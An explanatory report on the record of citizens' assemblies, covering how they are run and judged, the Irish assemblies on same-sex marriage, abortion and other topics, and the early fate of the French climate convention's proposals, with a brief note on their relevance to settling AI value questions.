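# The track record of citizens' assemblies on contested moral and policy questions

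## What is a citizens' assembly, and how can its record be judged?

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually about 50 to 200, whom organisers pick by lottery to study a public question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Filling a public role by lottery is called sortition, and the practice goes back to ancient Athens. A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public, which is any group of ordinary people chosen at least partly by lottery to learn about and discuss a public question. In *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019) say that participants in a mini-public must reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly, and must form, as far as possible, a representative subset of the population.

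The political scientist Robert Dahl sketched the modern version in 1989, according to *Deliberative mini-publics* (Harris, 2019). He imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens who would spend perhaps a year on one issue and then announce their choices. Few real bodies have come near that scale, but a database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists 733 lottery-based processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. The ones that made international news, such as the Irish assembly on abortion and the French climate convention, are a tiny part of that total.

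The record of citizens' assemblies now also bears on artificial intelligence. An AI value question is a question about how an AI system should behave that facts alone cannot settle because people's values differ. One example is how a chatbot should answer an adult who asks for help in thinking about assisted death. Designers cannot foresee every such question, and if they do not want to decide alone, they must refer some of these questions to other people. Panels chosen by lottery are one option. Citizens' assemblies have already taken on questions of this kind in public, so their successes and failures are some of the best evidence available on whether such panels would work well.

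### From commission to official response

The commissioning body is the government, parliament, company or other organisation that sets up an assembly, chooses the question it will consider and receives its recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises commissioning bodies to phrase the question neutrally, in plain language, and to promise publicly to respond to whatever the assembly recommends. (DemocracyNext is a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies and helps to design them, so its guidance describes good practice rather than the average case.) Securing the commitment and designing the process takes at least two months, and the lottery can take two more. Costs range from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

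The commissioning body is supposed to hire an outside operator rather than run the assembly itself, and specialists with differing views put together the evidence. The steering body consists of the people who set the agenda, choose the witnesses and design the votes, whatever their titles. They have a good deal of power, but most of the public will never learn their names.

The operator then sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to people picked at random, and those who are interested put their names forward. A second lottery fills the seats from these volunteers. It uses stratified selection, which means that the members must match the population on chosen traits, usually sex, age, region and some marker of social class such as education. If half the volunteers have a university degree but only a third of adults do, graduates get about a third of the seats.

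Stratification can only select from the people who accept the invitation. Young people, rural people and people on low incomes accept less often, so organisers try to compensate by sending extra letters to the areas where they live. Because attendance is voluntary, some self-selection always remains, as Harris notes. A few organisers also stratify by opinion. The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which met in Britain in 2017, balanced its members by how they had voted in the referendum on leaving the European Union.

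Once chosen, members get a briefing pack, which DemocracyNext suggests should be 50 to 200 pages long. They then hear from experts and advocates, question them, and ask for more speakers if they think a view is missing. The recommended minimum for the whole process is four full days, but many national assemblies have taken 15 to 25 days.

Members spend much of that time talking in small groups. Farrell and colleagues suggest seating seven or eight people at each round table with a trained facilitator, who runs the discussion and is meant to take no side. The facilitator draws out quiet members and stops loud ones from taking over. Organisers often reshuffle the tables between sessions so that no single personality shapes a group's discussion for long. Members of earlier assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands believed they had learned most in these small groups.

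Drafting takes several rounds, in which small groups write proposals and the full assembly reviews them. Members write the final report in some assemblies, but in others the secretariat writes it and so has some influence over what it emphasizes, even where members must approve the text.

The members then vote. There is an obvious case for a secret ballot on a divisive moral question, since it spares members from revealing their position to people they have spent months with. But practice varies. Farrell and colleagues list secret ballots, shows of hands and joint statements that record both agreement and disagreement. The procedure in DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* is a show of hands, and a recommendation enters the report only if 75 to 80% of members support it. Under a 75% threshold, the report would omit a proposal that 70 out of 100 members support, even though it would pass under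 majority rule.

Members present the report to the commissioning body in person. The follow-up is what that body then does with the recommendations. Ideally, according to DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly*, it publishes a reply that accepts or rejects each recommendation with reasons, reports on progress after three months, and reports again every six months after that. Most mini-publics have no formal authority, so few assemblies can insist on this, and a government can usually ignore a recommendation it dislikes.

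### Polls, juries, focus groups and referendums

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think when the pollster calls, however little they have thought about the issue. A citizens' assembly is meant to show what a similar group would conclude after learning about the issue and debating it.

A citizens' assembly more closely resembles a focus group. European Alternatives (2024), a civil society organisation, traces assemblies run by public authorities partly to focus groups, and describes an assembly as an enlarged focus group with more facilitated deliberation. The two can look much alike in the room, but a client's researchers draw the conclusions from a focus group, whereas assembly members vote on their own.

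Citizens' assemblies, like trial juries, choose their members by lottery, and advocates of sortition often compare the two. But Lafont (2017) points out in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that jury selection does not try to mirror the public. Courts remove jurors who seem likely to be biased. An assembly on abortion that removed everyone with a strong view on the subject would defeat its own purpose. A jury also decides a single case, and its verdict takes effect, whereas an assembly usually gives advice about a general rule.

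A deliberative poll is a mini-public that measures its participants' opinions before and after discussion but does not ask them for joint recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a random sample answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend with balanced briefing materials, small groups and competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. In a South Korean deliberative poll in 2011, for example, the share of participants who thought the country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Participants answer in confidence, which protects them from group pressure. Farrell and colleagues hold that a mini-public should produce a recommendation and do more than survey its members, which would make deliberative polls a borderline case, but Harris counts them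 as mini-publics.

In a referendum every voter can take part and the result may bind the government, but voters don't have to learn about the issue first. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, observe that deliberation and political equality have proved hard to achieve at the same time. Referendums favor equality, while assemblies favor deliberation. Some governments have combined the two by putting an assembly's recommendation to a national or regional vote.

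### Five tests

Scholars often divide the legitimacy of a mini-public into three parts, as Harris explains: input (who takes part, on what question and with what information), throughput (how they discuss and decide, and how free they are from outside influence) and output (what politicians and the wider public do with the result). This scheme is workable, but an assembly can do well on one element of a part and badly on another, so five narrower tests are easier to check against evidence.

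1. Resemblance to the public. Do the members match the population, in their opinions as well as their demographic traits? A panel can have the right mix of ages, sexes and regions and still show an attitude skew, a difference between members' opinions on the question and the public's.
2. Quality of reasoning. Do members learn the relevant facts, give reasons and take opposing arguments seriously? Researchers test knowledge with questionnaires and score transcripts with tools such as the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how well speakers justify their demands and how respectfully they treat one another.
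3. Independence from organisers. Would another competent steering body, with other witnesses and another ballot paper, have ended up with much the same answer?
4. Follow-up. Does the commissioning body act on the recommendations, or at least explain why it will not?
5. Public acceptance. Do people who were not in the room, above all those who dislike the answer, regard it as a fair way to have reached one?

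These are five separate qualities, and Lafont gives the clearest reason for distinguishing them. Mini-publics attract democrats, she argues, because they seem to be both a mirror of the people and a filter that improves raw opinion. But the filter works by changing the members' opinions. Suppose that 100 people arrive divided 50–50, just like the country, and leave divided 80–20. They no longer mirror what the country thinks. Defenders can reply that they mirror what the country would think if everyone had gone through the same weekends, and perhaps they do. But the rest of the country hasn't, and if the question goes to a referendum, voters who know nothing of the assembly's reasons will vote on the opinions they already had. Good reasoning can therefore move an assembly's views away from those of the public, whose acceptance it needs.

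The panel that looks most like the public is not necessarily the one that reasons best. Lafont suggests that if only the quality of the answer mattered, a panel might add some foreigners for diversity or leave out citizens with a stake in the outcome. Size creates a similar but more practical conflict, since a bigger panel represents more kinds of people but needs more time and money to deliberate well.

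An assembly can lack independence even when its members deliberate well, because they may be reasoning carefully from a lopsided set of witnesses. International observers of the G1000, a one-day citizens' summit in Belgium in 2011, judged that the experts who introduced its themes leaned somewhat to the left. The observers, including Harris, found no sign that this had swayed the results. A transcript full of courteous, well-supported argument would not have revealed the imbalance. For this reason, Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* urges researchers to examine who makes the procedural choices as well as the quality of the discussion.

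Whether a government follows up on an assembly's recommendations depends heavily on factors outside the assembly. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) concludes from case studies of climate panels in Belgium, Sweden and Ireland that impact requires strong political commitment. A high rate of follow-up can even be a bad sign, because a government that only commissions assemblies on questions where it expects to like the answer will adopt nearly everything they recommend.

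Even follow-up and acceptance together may not produce a new law. The government of British Columbia put its assembly's proposal for a new voting system straight to a referendum, as it had promised. The proposal won 57.4% of the vote but failed because the government had required 60%.

### Limits of the evidence

The assemblies people write about are not a random sample of those that have taken place. In *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation*, Spada and Ryan reviewed seven political science journals from 2006 to July 2016 and found 151 empirical articles on deliberation. Of these, 97 (64%) presented best practices. Seven (under 5%) examined something their own authors regarded as a failure, and none of the seven appeared in the five top-ranked journals. One of the two researchers did the coding, and not blind, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but the imbalance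 is too large to be explained by this alone.

Nobody has a good figure for how often citizens' assemblies fail. The closest evidence Spada and Ryan offer is a census of participatory budgeting in Brazil, in which residents help decide how a city spends its money. On average, only about half of those programmes survived four years. Participatory budgeting does not rely on a lottery, so the figure does not apply to assemblies, but it suggests how much a complete count can differ from the published success stories.

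Selection starts even earlier, when politicians decide whether to hold an assembly, on what subject and in what form. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, Christian Democratic governments tend to commission small, short panels that collect opinions rather than craft recommendations, although the numbers for some other party families are too small to say much about them. Assemblies with generous budgets and ample time probably had sympathetic sponsors from the start, and such sponsors are also more likely to act on the results.

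The harder problem is that nobody observes what would have happened without the assembly. Suppose one government has privately decided to change the law on a divisive matter before it convenes an assembly, while another opposes the change until its assembly's report persuades it. If both assemblies recommend the change and both parliaments pass it, a researcher who compares the recommendations with the statute book will find a perfect match in each case, even though only the second assembly affected the law. The Irish abortion assembly, the best-known example, met after almost 35 years of campaigning, as Suiter points out in *Embedding Deliberation in the Political Process*.

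The missing comparison weakens some of the five tests more than others. Anyone can compare an assembly's members with census data. To find out whether deliberation changes minds, researchers can survey similar people who stayed at home. But a country changes its abortion law once, and researchers cannot observe what it would have done without an assembly. Usually the best they can do is establish what decision-makers wanted before the assembly met, and credit the assembly only with changes in their positions. This works tolerably well when politicians have put their views on record, but badly otherwise.

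A last difficulty is that assemblies are mostly evaluated by their own members. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* cite a 2020 review in which 67% of evaluations consisted of members' own reports, 17% were academic analyses and only 7% were independent evaluations. Members know whether they got a chance to speak, but most have never attended another assembly to compare theirs with, and it is hard for them to notice that a witness was left out.

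Academics need the organisers' permission to observe the small groups, and organisers have reasons to be careful about whom they admit. Spada and Ryan describe a crowded market in which the firms and charities that run these events badly want academic validation, because even minor criticism may give a political opponent grounds for scrapping the project. Confidentiality agreements for the academics on their research boards are becoming common. On this account, researchers are tempted to publish on what members learned, where the findings are generally good, and to avoid asking whether the event changed any policy. Some of the leading researchers also have roles in the events they study. Fishkin, whose method is a registered trademark, has directed or advised every deliberative poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists. These pressures are a reason to give extra weight to unfavourable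 findings that are published, though they don't show that the favourable ones are wrong.

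## Did Ireland's assemblies change the law on marriage and abortion?

Irish voters legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and removed a constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, in each case after a citizens' assembly had recommended the change. Neither assembly could make the change itself, because only a referendum can amend the constitution, and the parliament (the Oireachtas) decides what goes to a referendum. The majorities for reform mostly existed before the assemblies met, but the abortion assembly probably led politicians to act sooner and go further. Other Irish assemblies have had less effect, and voters have rejected three amendments that grew out of their work.

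### Marriage, 2012 to 2015

After the financial crisis of 2008, Irish parties competed to promise political reform. The centre-right Fine Gael and the centre-left Labour formed a coalition in 2011 with rival plans for reviewing the constitution. *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, by Saintraint and Suiter, describes their compromise, a Convention on the Constitution with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. Same-sex marriage was one of its topics. Labour's leader had called it the civil rights issue of the generation, while Fine Gael was divided and had no agreed position.

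In 2013 the Convention voted by 79 to 19, with one member giving no opinion, to allow same-sex marriage, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. Even if all 33 politicians voted in favour, so did at least 46 of the 66 citizens, or 70%. Members also voted by 78 to 17 for a "directive" amendment, which would require the state to provide for same-sex marriage, over one that would only permit it to do so.

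The government replied in December 2013 and put an amendment to the voters in May 2015. It passed by 1,201,607 votes to 734,300, or 62% to 38%, on a turnout of 60.5%, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*. The Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* notes that this was the first time an assembly's recommendation had won a national vote.

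It is hard to say how much of this the Convention caused. A governing party already wanted the reform, and in 2013 I-CONnect described the Convention's vote as "not unexpected" and the recognition of same-sex marriage as "seemingly inevitable". The Convention did let Fine Gael move towards a referendum without first settling its internal disagreement. That may have brought the referendum forward, but a coalition that included Labour might well have held one without the Convention.

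### What the 99 citizens recommended on abortion

Abortion was a harder case. In 1983 voters had added the Eighth Amendment (Article 40.3.3) to the constitution, giving the "unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. By 2016 the law allowed abortion only when the woman's life was at risk, including from suicide. Fine Gael had no majority after that year's election and needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who made action on abortion a condition of joining the government. In response, the government set up a citizens' assembly with abortion as the first of five topics.

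This time none of the members were politicians. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*, suspect that many politicians preferred to avoid the subject. RED C, a market research company, recruited 99 citizens by knocking on doors, with quotas for age, sex, social class and region. A breach of the recruitment rules was discovered in early 2018, but it concerned members who joined after the abortion votes. The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, as chair.

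Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups and six women whom the Eighth Amendment had directly affected. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. Laffoy had planned four weekends but added a fifth so that members would have time to work on the ballot papers before voting. The ballots were secret and came in sequence, so that each result determined what members voted on next. She later gave the results to a parliamentary committee, in a transcript published by the Oireachtas (2017):

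| Proposal | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| Do not keep Article 40.3.3 in full | 87% |
| Replace or amend it, rather than simply delete it | 56% |
| Replace it with a provision that explicitly authorises parliament to legislate on abortion | 57% |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% |

Members also backed each of 12 specific grounds for abortion, by majorities from 72% for socio-economic reasons to 99% for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life.

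The vote to replace the article rather than delete it puzzled many observers, because campaigners had spent years calling for "repeal". I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* attributes the confusion partly to the order of the ballots, because the purpose of the replacement became clear only later. Laffoy explained that members wanted the article gone and, "for the avoidance of doubt", wanted a provision in the constitution making clear that abortion was a matter for parliament. The vote on the replacement text was the closest, with a count of 51 to 38 according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*.

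The recommendation that attracted most attention was abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. Rather than voting on that limit as a separate proposal, members chose between "never", up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no time limit and no opinion for each possible reason for an abortion. On abortion without restriction as to reasons, 29 members (36%) chose "never", according to The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions*. This implies that about 81 members gave an opinion and about 52 were in favour. Of those in favour, 48%, or about 25, chose 12 weeks, and the other 27 or so wanted a later limit or none. Fewer than a third of those with an opinion therefore chose 12 weeks, but it was the middle position, since 29 members wanted a stricter rule and about 27 wanted a looser one.

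Campaigners on both sides were suspicious of the process. Ailbhe Smyth, of the Coalition to Repeal the Eighth Amendment, welcomed the result but told The Journal that the government had "cynically" set up the assembly to avoid a difficult decision. Cora Sherlock, of the Pro Life Campaign, accused the assembly of being one-sided and said it was far from certain that a referendum would pass.

### From the ballots to the statute book

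Parliament set up a special committee to consider the assembly's report. According to *Committee recommends repealing the Eighth* (2017), the committee held three months of hearings, then voted 14 to 6, with its chair abstaining, to recommend repealing the Eighth Amendment, and 12 to 5, with four abstentions, to recommend abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. The committee members were less united than the citizens had been, but they accepted the most controversial proposal.

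The Oireachtas committee did not accept all of the assembly's recommendations on abortion. According to Abortion Rights Campaign's *Why the Oireachtas Committee voted for Repeal*, the committee would allow abortion after 12 weeks only for fatal foetal abnormalities and risks to the woman's health. This left out two grounds that large majorities of the assembly had backed, significant but non-fatal foetal abnormality (80%) and socio-economic reasons (72%), for which the assembly had recommended a 22-week limit.

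On 25 May 2018, voters approved the constitutional change by 66.4% to 33.6%, on a 64% turnout. The amendment removed the ban and authorised parliament to legislate on abortion, much as the assembly had asked in its third ballot. Parliament passed the new law at the end of the year. *From the Grassroots to the Oireachtas*, a human rights analysis of the reform, calls it a momentous step but objects that the law still rests on a criminal framework and contains barriers with no basis in medical evidence.

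Commentators often compare the assembly's 64% vote on abortion with the 66% vote in the referendum, but the two votes were on different questions. In the assembly, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, while 66% of voters agreed to let parliament legislate. A voter could easily favour the second without the first. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland* nevertheless calls the similarity "a striking correlation", and Saintraint and Suiter cite the same figures as evidence that the two votes mirrored each other. The nearest equivalent to the referendum is the assembly's first ballot, in which 87% voted against keeping the Eighth Amendment in full. The match isn't exact, since someone who wanted only an exception for rape could have voted with the 87% and then voted No in the referendum, but the comparison still suggests that the assembly was noticeably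 more liberal than the country.

### Were the members more liberal from the start?

The main study of members' opinions is *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020). Farrell and Suiter's team were the assembly's official researchers, funded jointly by its secretariat and the Irish Research Council, and they surveyed members on paper at the start and end of each weekend. They expected members to favour reform from the outset, and those who were undecided or opposed to become more liberal.

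The organisers had to approve the survey questions, and they did not allow any about members' opinions on abortion until the third weekend, after members had heard two weekends of evidence. The researchers then asked whether "the current constitutional position on abortion should remain as it is", on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For comparison, the polling company Ireland Thinks telephoned 1,029 adults in late February and early March 2017 and asked how they would vote in a referendum to repeal the Eighth Amendment.

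| | Favoured change | Undecided or no answer | Opposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National poll (1,029 people) | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Members, start of third weekend (89) | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Members, end of fifth weekend (87) | 86% | 8% | 6% |

A much larger share of members than of the public favoured change. Counting everybody, the shares were 62% of members and 38% of the public. Counting only people who took a side, they were 87% (55 of 63) and 62% (389 of 624). The study gives only the 62% figure for public support for repeal, which makes the members look typical because it leaves out people who didn't know or wouldn't say, while the members' 62% includes the undecided.

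Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of this size between the assembly and the public. At the third weekend, 88 members answered the question and 8 opposed change. A random sample of 88 people from a public in which 22.8% opposed change would include about 20 opponents on average (88 × 0.228 ≈ 20). The standard deviation, which measures how much such samples typically vary, is √(88 × 0.228 × 0.772), or about 4. The assembly's count was therefore about three standard deviations below the average, and a random draw would produce so few opponents less than once in a thousand attempts.

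The calculation rules out bad luck, but not the other differences between the two surveys. The poll told people that repeal meant removing the "right to life of an unborn child", a phrase that probably put some of them off and that the question for members did not include. Someone who wanted a small exception to the ban could also disagree that the law should "remain as it is" and still oppose repeal. And some members may have dropped their opposition during the first two weekends, in which case the evidence they heard, rather than recruitment, explains part of the gap.

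Another question avoids both problems. From the first weekend, the researchers asked members whether "the Constitution in its current form should be changed", and the poll used the same words. Of the 75 members who answered that weekend, four (5%) disagreed, compared with 22% of the public. In a random sample of that size, about 16 people would be expected to disagree. This is an indirect measure, since people can want to change a constitution for many reasons, but members' answers to the two questions were fairly strongly correlated (with a magnitude of 0.54).

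The same figures make it look less likely that the skew came from filling the assembly with supporters of change. At the first weekend, 53% of members agreed that the constitution should change, almost identical to the 52% in the national poll. The assembly had fewer conservative opponents of change than the public did, and undecided members had taken their places (41%, against 26% of the public).

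Farrell and colleagues think that conservatives probably excluded themselves. Recruiters told people on the doorstep that abortion would be on the agenda, while coverage of the repeal campaign was growing quickly, and people who felt out of step with the national mood may have declined. The recruiters also turned away anyone who had campaigned, or planned to campaign, on any of the assembly's topics. This rule applied to both sides, but it may have discouraged some people from joining. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers cannot test it because they have no data on the people who refused.

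### How members' opinions moved

The share of members in favour of change rose from 62% at the start of the third weekend to 86% at the end of the fifth. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers took the first and last answers of the 74 members who had responded both times and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare shifts in one direction with shifts in the other. The result was p = 0.026, meaning that if members had no real tendency to move either way, an imbalance at least this large would appear about 2.6% of the time.

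A second analysis, of 431 responses from 83 members, found that most of the movement came from people who began undecided. Opponents also moved in a liberal direction, but there were too few of them to show much about how conservatives in general respond to deliberation. Members without a university degree changed their answers more than graduates did, after allowing for how much room each had to move. Those who said they knew little about the subject did not change more than the rest.

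These surveys cannot show why members changed their views. The evidence may have persuaded undecided members, or they may have drifted towards the majority opinion at their table, and the researchers say they lack the data to tell these apart. The surveys also had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, so the national debate outside the assembly could account for some of the change.

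### Did the assembly cause the reform or ratify it?

Sceptics can cite considerable evidence that voters had made up their minds before the assembly reported. In an exit poll at the February 2016 general election, voters placed their views on abortion on a scale from 0 (a total ban) to 10 (freely available to all women). The average was 6.07, and 46% chose 7 or higher. Thirteen polls by five companies before the referendum averaged 65% for change and 35% against, almost exactly the final result. Reidy's chapter *The 2018 abortion referendum*, subtitled "over before it began!", places the vote at the end of decades of economic growth and social modernisation that had eroded Irish conservatism. The United Nations Human Rights Committee had also demanded action on the ban.

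Farrell and colleagues found no jump in support for change after the assembly reported in April 2017, which suggests that it did not convert large numbers of voters. Their poll from just before the report closely resembles the later ones. They also cite research in which voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, and they suggest that the assembly may have influenced these voters. But supporters of reform had more reason to follow an assembly that agreed with them, so their support could just as well explain why they knew more about it.

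The case that the assembly influenced politicians is stronger. Majority support in the polls had not made them act, and they had some reason for caution. Well-funded No campaigns had swayed public opinion in earlier Irish referendums on moral issues, and almost four in ten people in the 2017 poll would not say how they would vote. An ordinary poll could not show whether support would survive a long argument. The assembly offered some evidence that it would, because its members had heard both sides at length and had become more liberal. This evidence was weaker than it looked, since so few opponents took part, but politicians seem to have found it convincing.

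The assembly's influence is easiest to see in how far the reform went. Pundits had expected a more cautious report, and an Irish Times journalist wrote that the results were "more liberal than most would have imagined likely". Eight months later, a committee of politicians endorsed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The public appeared to support this by then too, with a RED C poll for Amnesty International putting support at 60% in October 2017. But Amnesty was campaigning for reform, and the assembly had already made the idea familiar, so the poll doesn't show that most people would have chosen a 12-week limit beforehand. Without the assembly's report, the committee might have proposed abortion only for rape, fatal abnormality and risks to health, a much smaller change.

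The assembly therefore probably did not create the majority for ending the ban, but it is fairly likely to have widened the reform. Its effect on the timing is less certain. Zappone's support depended on the government acting on abortion, and without an assembly the issue might have gone directly to a parliamentary committee, which could have been faster or ended in deadlock.

### Why Irish politicians call assemblies

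Politicians' accounts support the idea that assemblies mainly help them act on subjects they find dangerous. In 2023 Saintraint and Suiter interviewed 13 politicians from five parties, along with four organisers. The politicians described assemblies as a convenient way to settle coalition talks. Parties that cannot agree on a policy can often agree to refer it to an assembly, and the smaller party gets its issue on the agenda without forcing the larger one to commit. Marriage in 2011 and abortion in 2016 fit this pattern, as does biodiversity in 2020, when the Greens were negotiating with Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil, the other large centre-right party.

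Assemblies also give politicians political cover. A politician with conservative voters can say that ordinary citizens, rather than the party, proposed the change. Interviewees readily explained this tactic but attributed it to others, not their own parties. Some said assemblies were a useful way to gauge the public mood. Others complained that they were a way of "kicking the can down the road" or abdicating responsibility.

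Parties' views on assemblies can change quickly. Fianna Fáil's 2020 manifesto dismissed a proposed assembly on a directly elected mayor as an "unnecessary delaying tactic", but later that year the party entered a coalition that promised four assemblies. Parties that cared most about a policy were often reluctant to refer it to an assembly because they preferred to legislate while they had the chance.

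The Irish successes should be read in light of how politicians use assemblies. Politicians tend to choose them for subjects on which change is already conceivable but awkward. They told Saintraint and Suiter that they could usually predict the general direction of the recommendations, though not how far they would go. They also insisted that elected representatives must have the final say. This lets them cite an assembly's authority when they like a recommendation and ignore it when they don't, which the researchers call cherry-picking.

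### The recommendations that failed

On the day that voters approved same-sex marriage, they rejected another amendment, which would have lowered the minimum age for presidential candidates. The same members of the Convention had recommended both, working under the same rules. Their endorsement was not enough to pass a proposal that few voters wanted.

Most of the Convention's proposals never went to a referendum. It made 38 recommendations, 18 of which needed a constitutional amendment, according to the Citizens' Assembly (2023). The government replied to all nine of its reports, but only the two amendments of May 2015 were put to voters during the following three years. A referendum on blasphemy took place in October 2018, four years after the government responded to the Convention's report on it.

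The 2016–18 assembly's recommendations on topics other than abortion also received little response. Its members spent nine and a half days on abortion, four on climate change and one on fixed-term parliaments. Parliament set up a committee to consider the climate proposals. But Farrell, Suiter and Harris found that by October 2018 the government had not responded to the recommendations on ageing, referendums or fixed-term parliaments, even though the resolution creating the assembly included a promise to respond to every recommendation.

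The most dramatic failure came in March 2024, after an assembly on gender equality that met in 2020 and 2021. Parliament had given the assembly six tasks, which its chair described as "a bit of a shopping list", and it produced 45 recommendations. In *Evaluation Report of the Irish Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality*, Suiter, Park and colleagues (2021) judged the assembly very well run, but warned that such a long list would give the government more scope to pick the items it liked.

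One subject was the constitution's article on women's work in the home. The government proposed replacing it with wording that the state would "strive to support" care within families, which critics thought too weak. An opinion article in The Irish Times (2024) argued that the government had ignored the assembly's recommendations on care, as an earlier government had ignored the Convention's 2013 request for "a reasonable level of support" for carers. A second amendment would have widened the definition of the family to include "durable relationships" outside marriage. *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that 73.9% of voters rejected the care amendment and 67.7% rejected the family amendment, on a turnout of 44.4%.

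These defeats can't be blamed entirely on the government's drafting, because nobody knows whether the assembly's own version would have passed, and people voted No for different reasons, some because they thought the changes went too far. But the result wasn't a verdict on the assembly's proposals either, because voters never saw them. The defeats do disprove the idea, which the abortion vote had encouraged among politicians, that a successful assembly reliably predicts that a referendum will pass. Doyle writes in *Have we reached the end of the age of Irish referendums?* that the political momentum for constitutional change has stalled since then.

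Assemblies on ordinary policy do not face this risk, because the government can act on their recommendations without a referendum. But it can also do very little without anyone noticing. The assembly on biodiversity loss met from May 2022 to January 2023. A parliamentary committee supported all of its recommendations, and in 2024 the government supported all but ten, according to the assembly's chair, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026), in *Reflections from the Chair*. This looks far better than the Convention's record, but a government can support a recommendation without funding it or changing the law, so the figure measures agreement rather than results.

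The drugs assembly, which reported in 2024, has met more political resistance. In June 2026 the parliamentary committee considering its report recommended decriminalising the possession of drugs for personal use (Hosford, 2026, *Oireachtas committee backs decriminalisation of drugs for personal use*). Within a week, senior sources in Fianna Fáil, by then back in government with Fine Gael, said they had no intention of pursuing the committee's proposals (The Irish Times, 2026, *Government unlikely to pursue drug decriminalisation proposals*). Two ministers, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill and James Lawless, repeated their support for decriminalisation, while Simon Harris and Jim O'Callaghan, senior figures in the two governing parties, had reservations (Burne, 2026, *Ministers insist they back previous drugs decriminalisation recommendations*). In October 2026 Carroll MacNeill, the health minister,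 launched a national drugs strategy to 2030. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called it "a fudge on decriminalisation" that nevertheless brought policy a little closer to existing practice.

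## What became of the French climate convention's proposals, and is its fate typical?

The French state carried out about a fifth of the climate convention's proposals as the members wrote them, and about half in a changed form. Other counts make the record look much better or much worse, mostly because they measure different things. The outcome was probably not unusual for a citizens' assembly, but so many people think of the convention as a failure largely because of the unusual promise that came before it.

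### A promise to act "without filter"

In November 2018 protesters in yellow safety vests began to occupy roundabouts across France. They objected to a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit that mainly affected rural roads, and tax cuts for the rich. The government responded with a "Grand National Debate", which included 10,000 local meetings and 18 short regional conferences of citizens chosen by lottery. A group of activists called the Gilets Citoyens wanted a full assembly on climate, and President Emmanuel Macron announced one on 25 April 2019, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). (Terra Nova is a think tank whose director co-chaired the convention.)

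Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who were part of a team of 30 researchers allowed to observe the sessions, give the most detailed history in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. In a letter, the prime minister asked 150 citizens for measures to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The phrase was meant to prevent another revolt like the one over the carbon tax. The convention began in October 2019, and the organisers planned six three-day sessions. The members asked for a seventh, and a transport strike and the Covid-19 lockdown then delayed the end until June 2020. The cost rose from a planned €4.5 million to €6.7 million.

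Macron promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. In return he wanted texts that the state could use as they stood, and the organisers appointed six legal experts to help the members draft them. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier assembly that had such a group.

Macron's promise was narrower than many people remember. According to Terra Nova, it covered only the most fully developed proposals. Parliament also has no obligation to pass a text that a president sends it. But Macron's party led the majority in the National Assembly, the lower house, and could expect to pass most of its bills, so the convention's members had good reason to take his promise as a commitment to act.

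The convention's final report ran to 460 pages and contained 149 proposals. The members grouped these into 44 blocks for the vote and approved 43, nearly all with at least 85% support. The rejected block would have cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. A proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h passed with only 60%. The members also decided not to ask for referendums on most of their proposals.

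On 29 June 2020 Macron accepted 146 proposals and used what he called his "jokers" to refuse three: the lower speed limit, a 4% tax on company dividends to pay for climate action, and a change to the constitution's preamble that he thought would place the protection of nature above all liberties. By December he was complaining that some members had gone too far. DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) reports that he said a text did not become "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it. Cyril Dion, a film director who had helped to oversee the convention, launched a petition to "save" it, which gathered more than 500,000 signatures.

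The government sent a climate bill to parliament in February 2021. The government's own impact assessment estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, suspected that even this estimate was too high. Members of the National Assembly tabled more than 7,000 amendments. The two chambers agreed on a final law in July.

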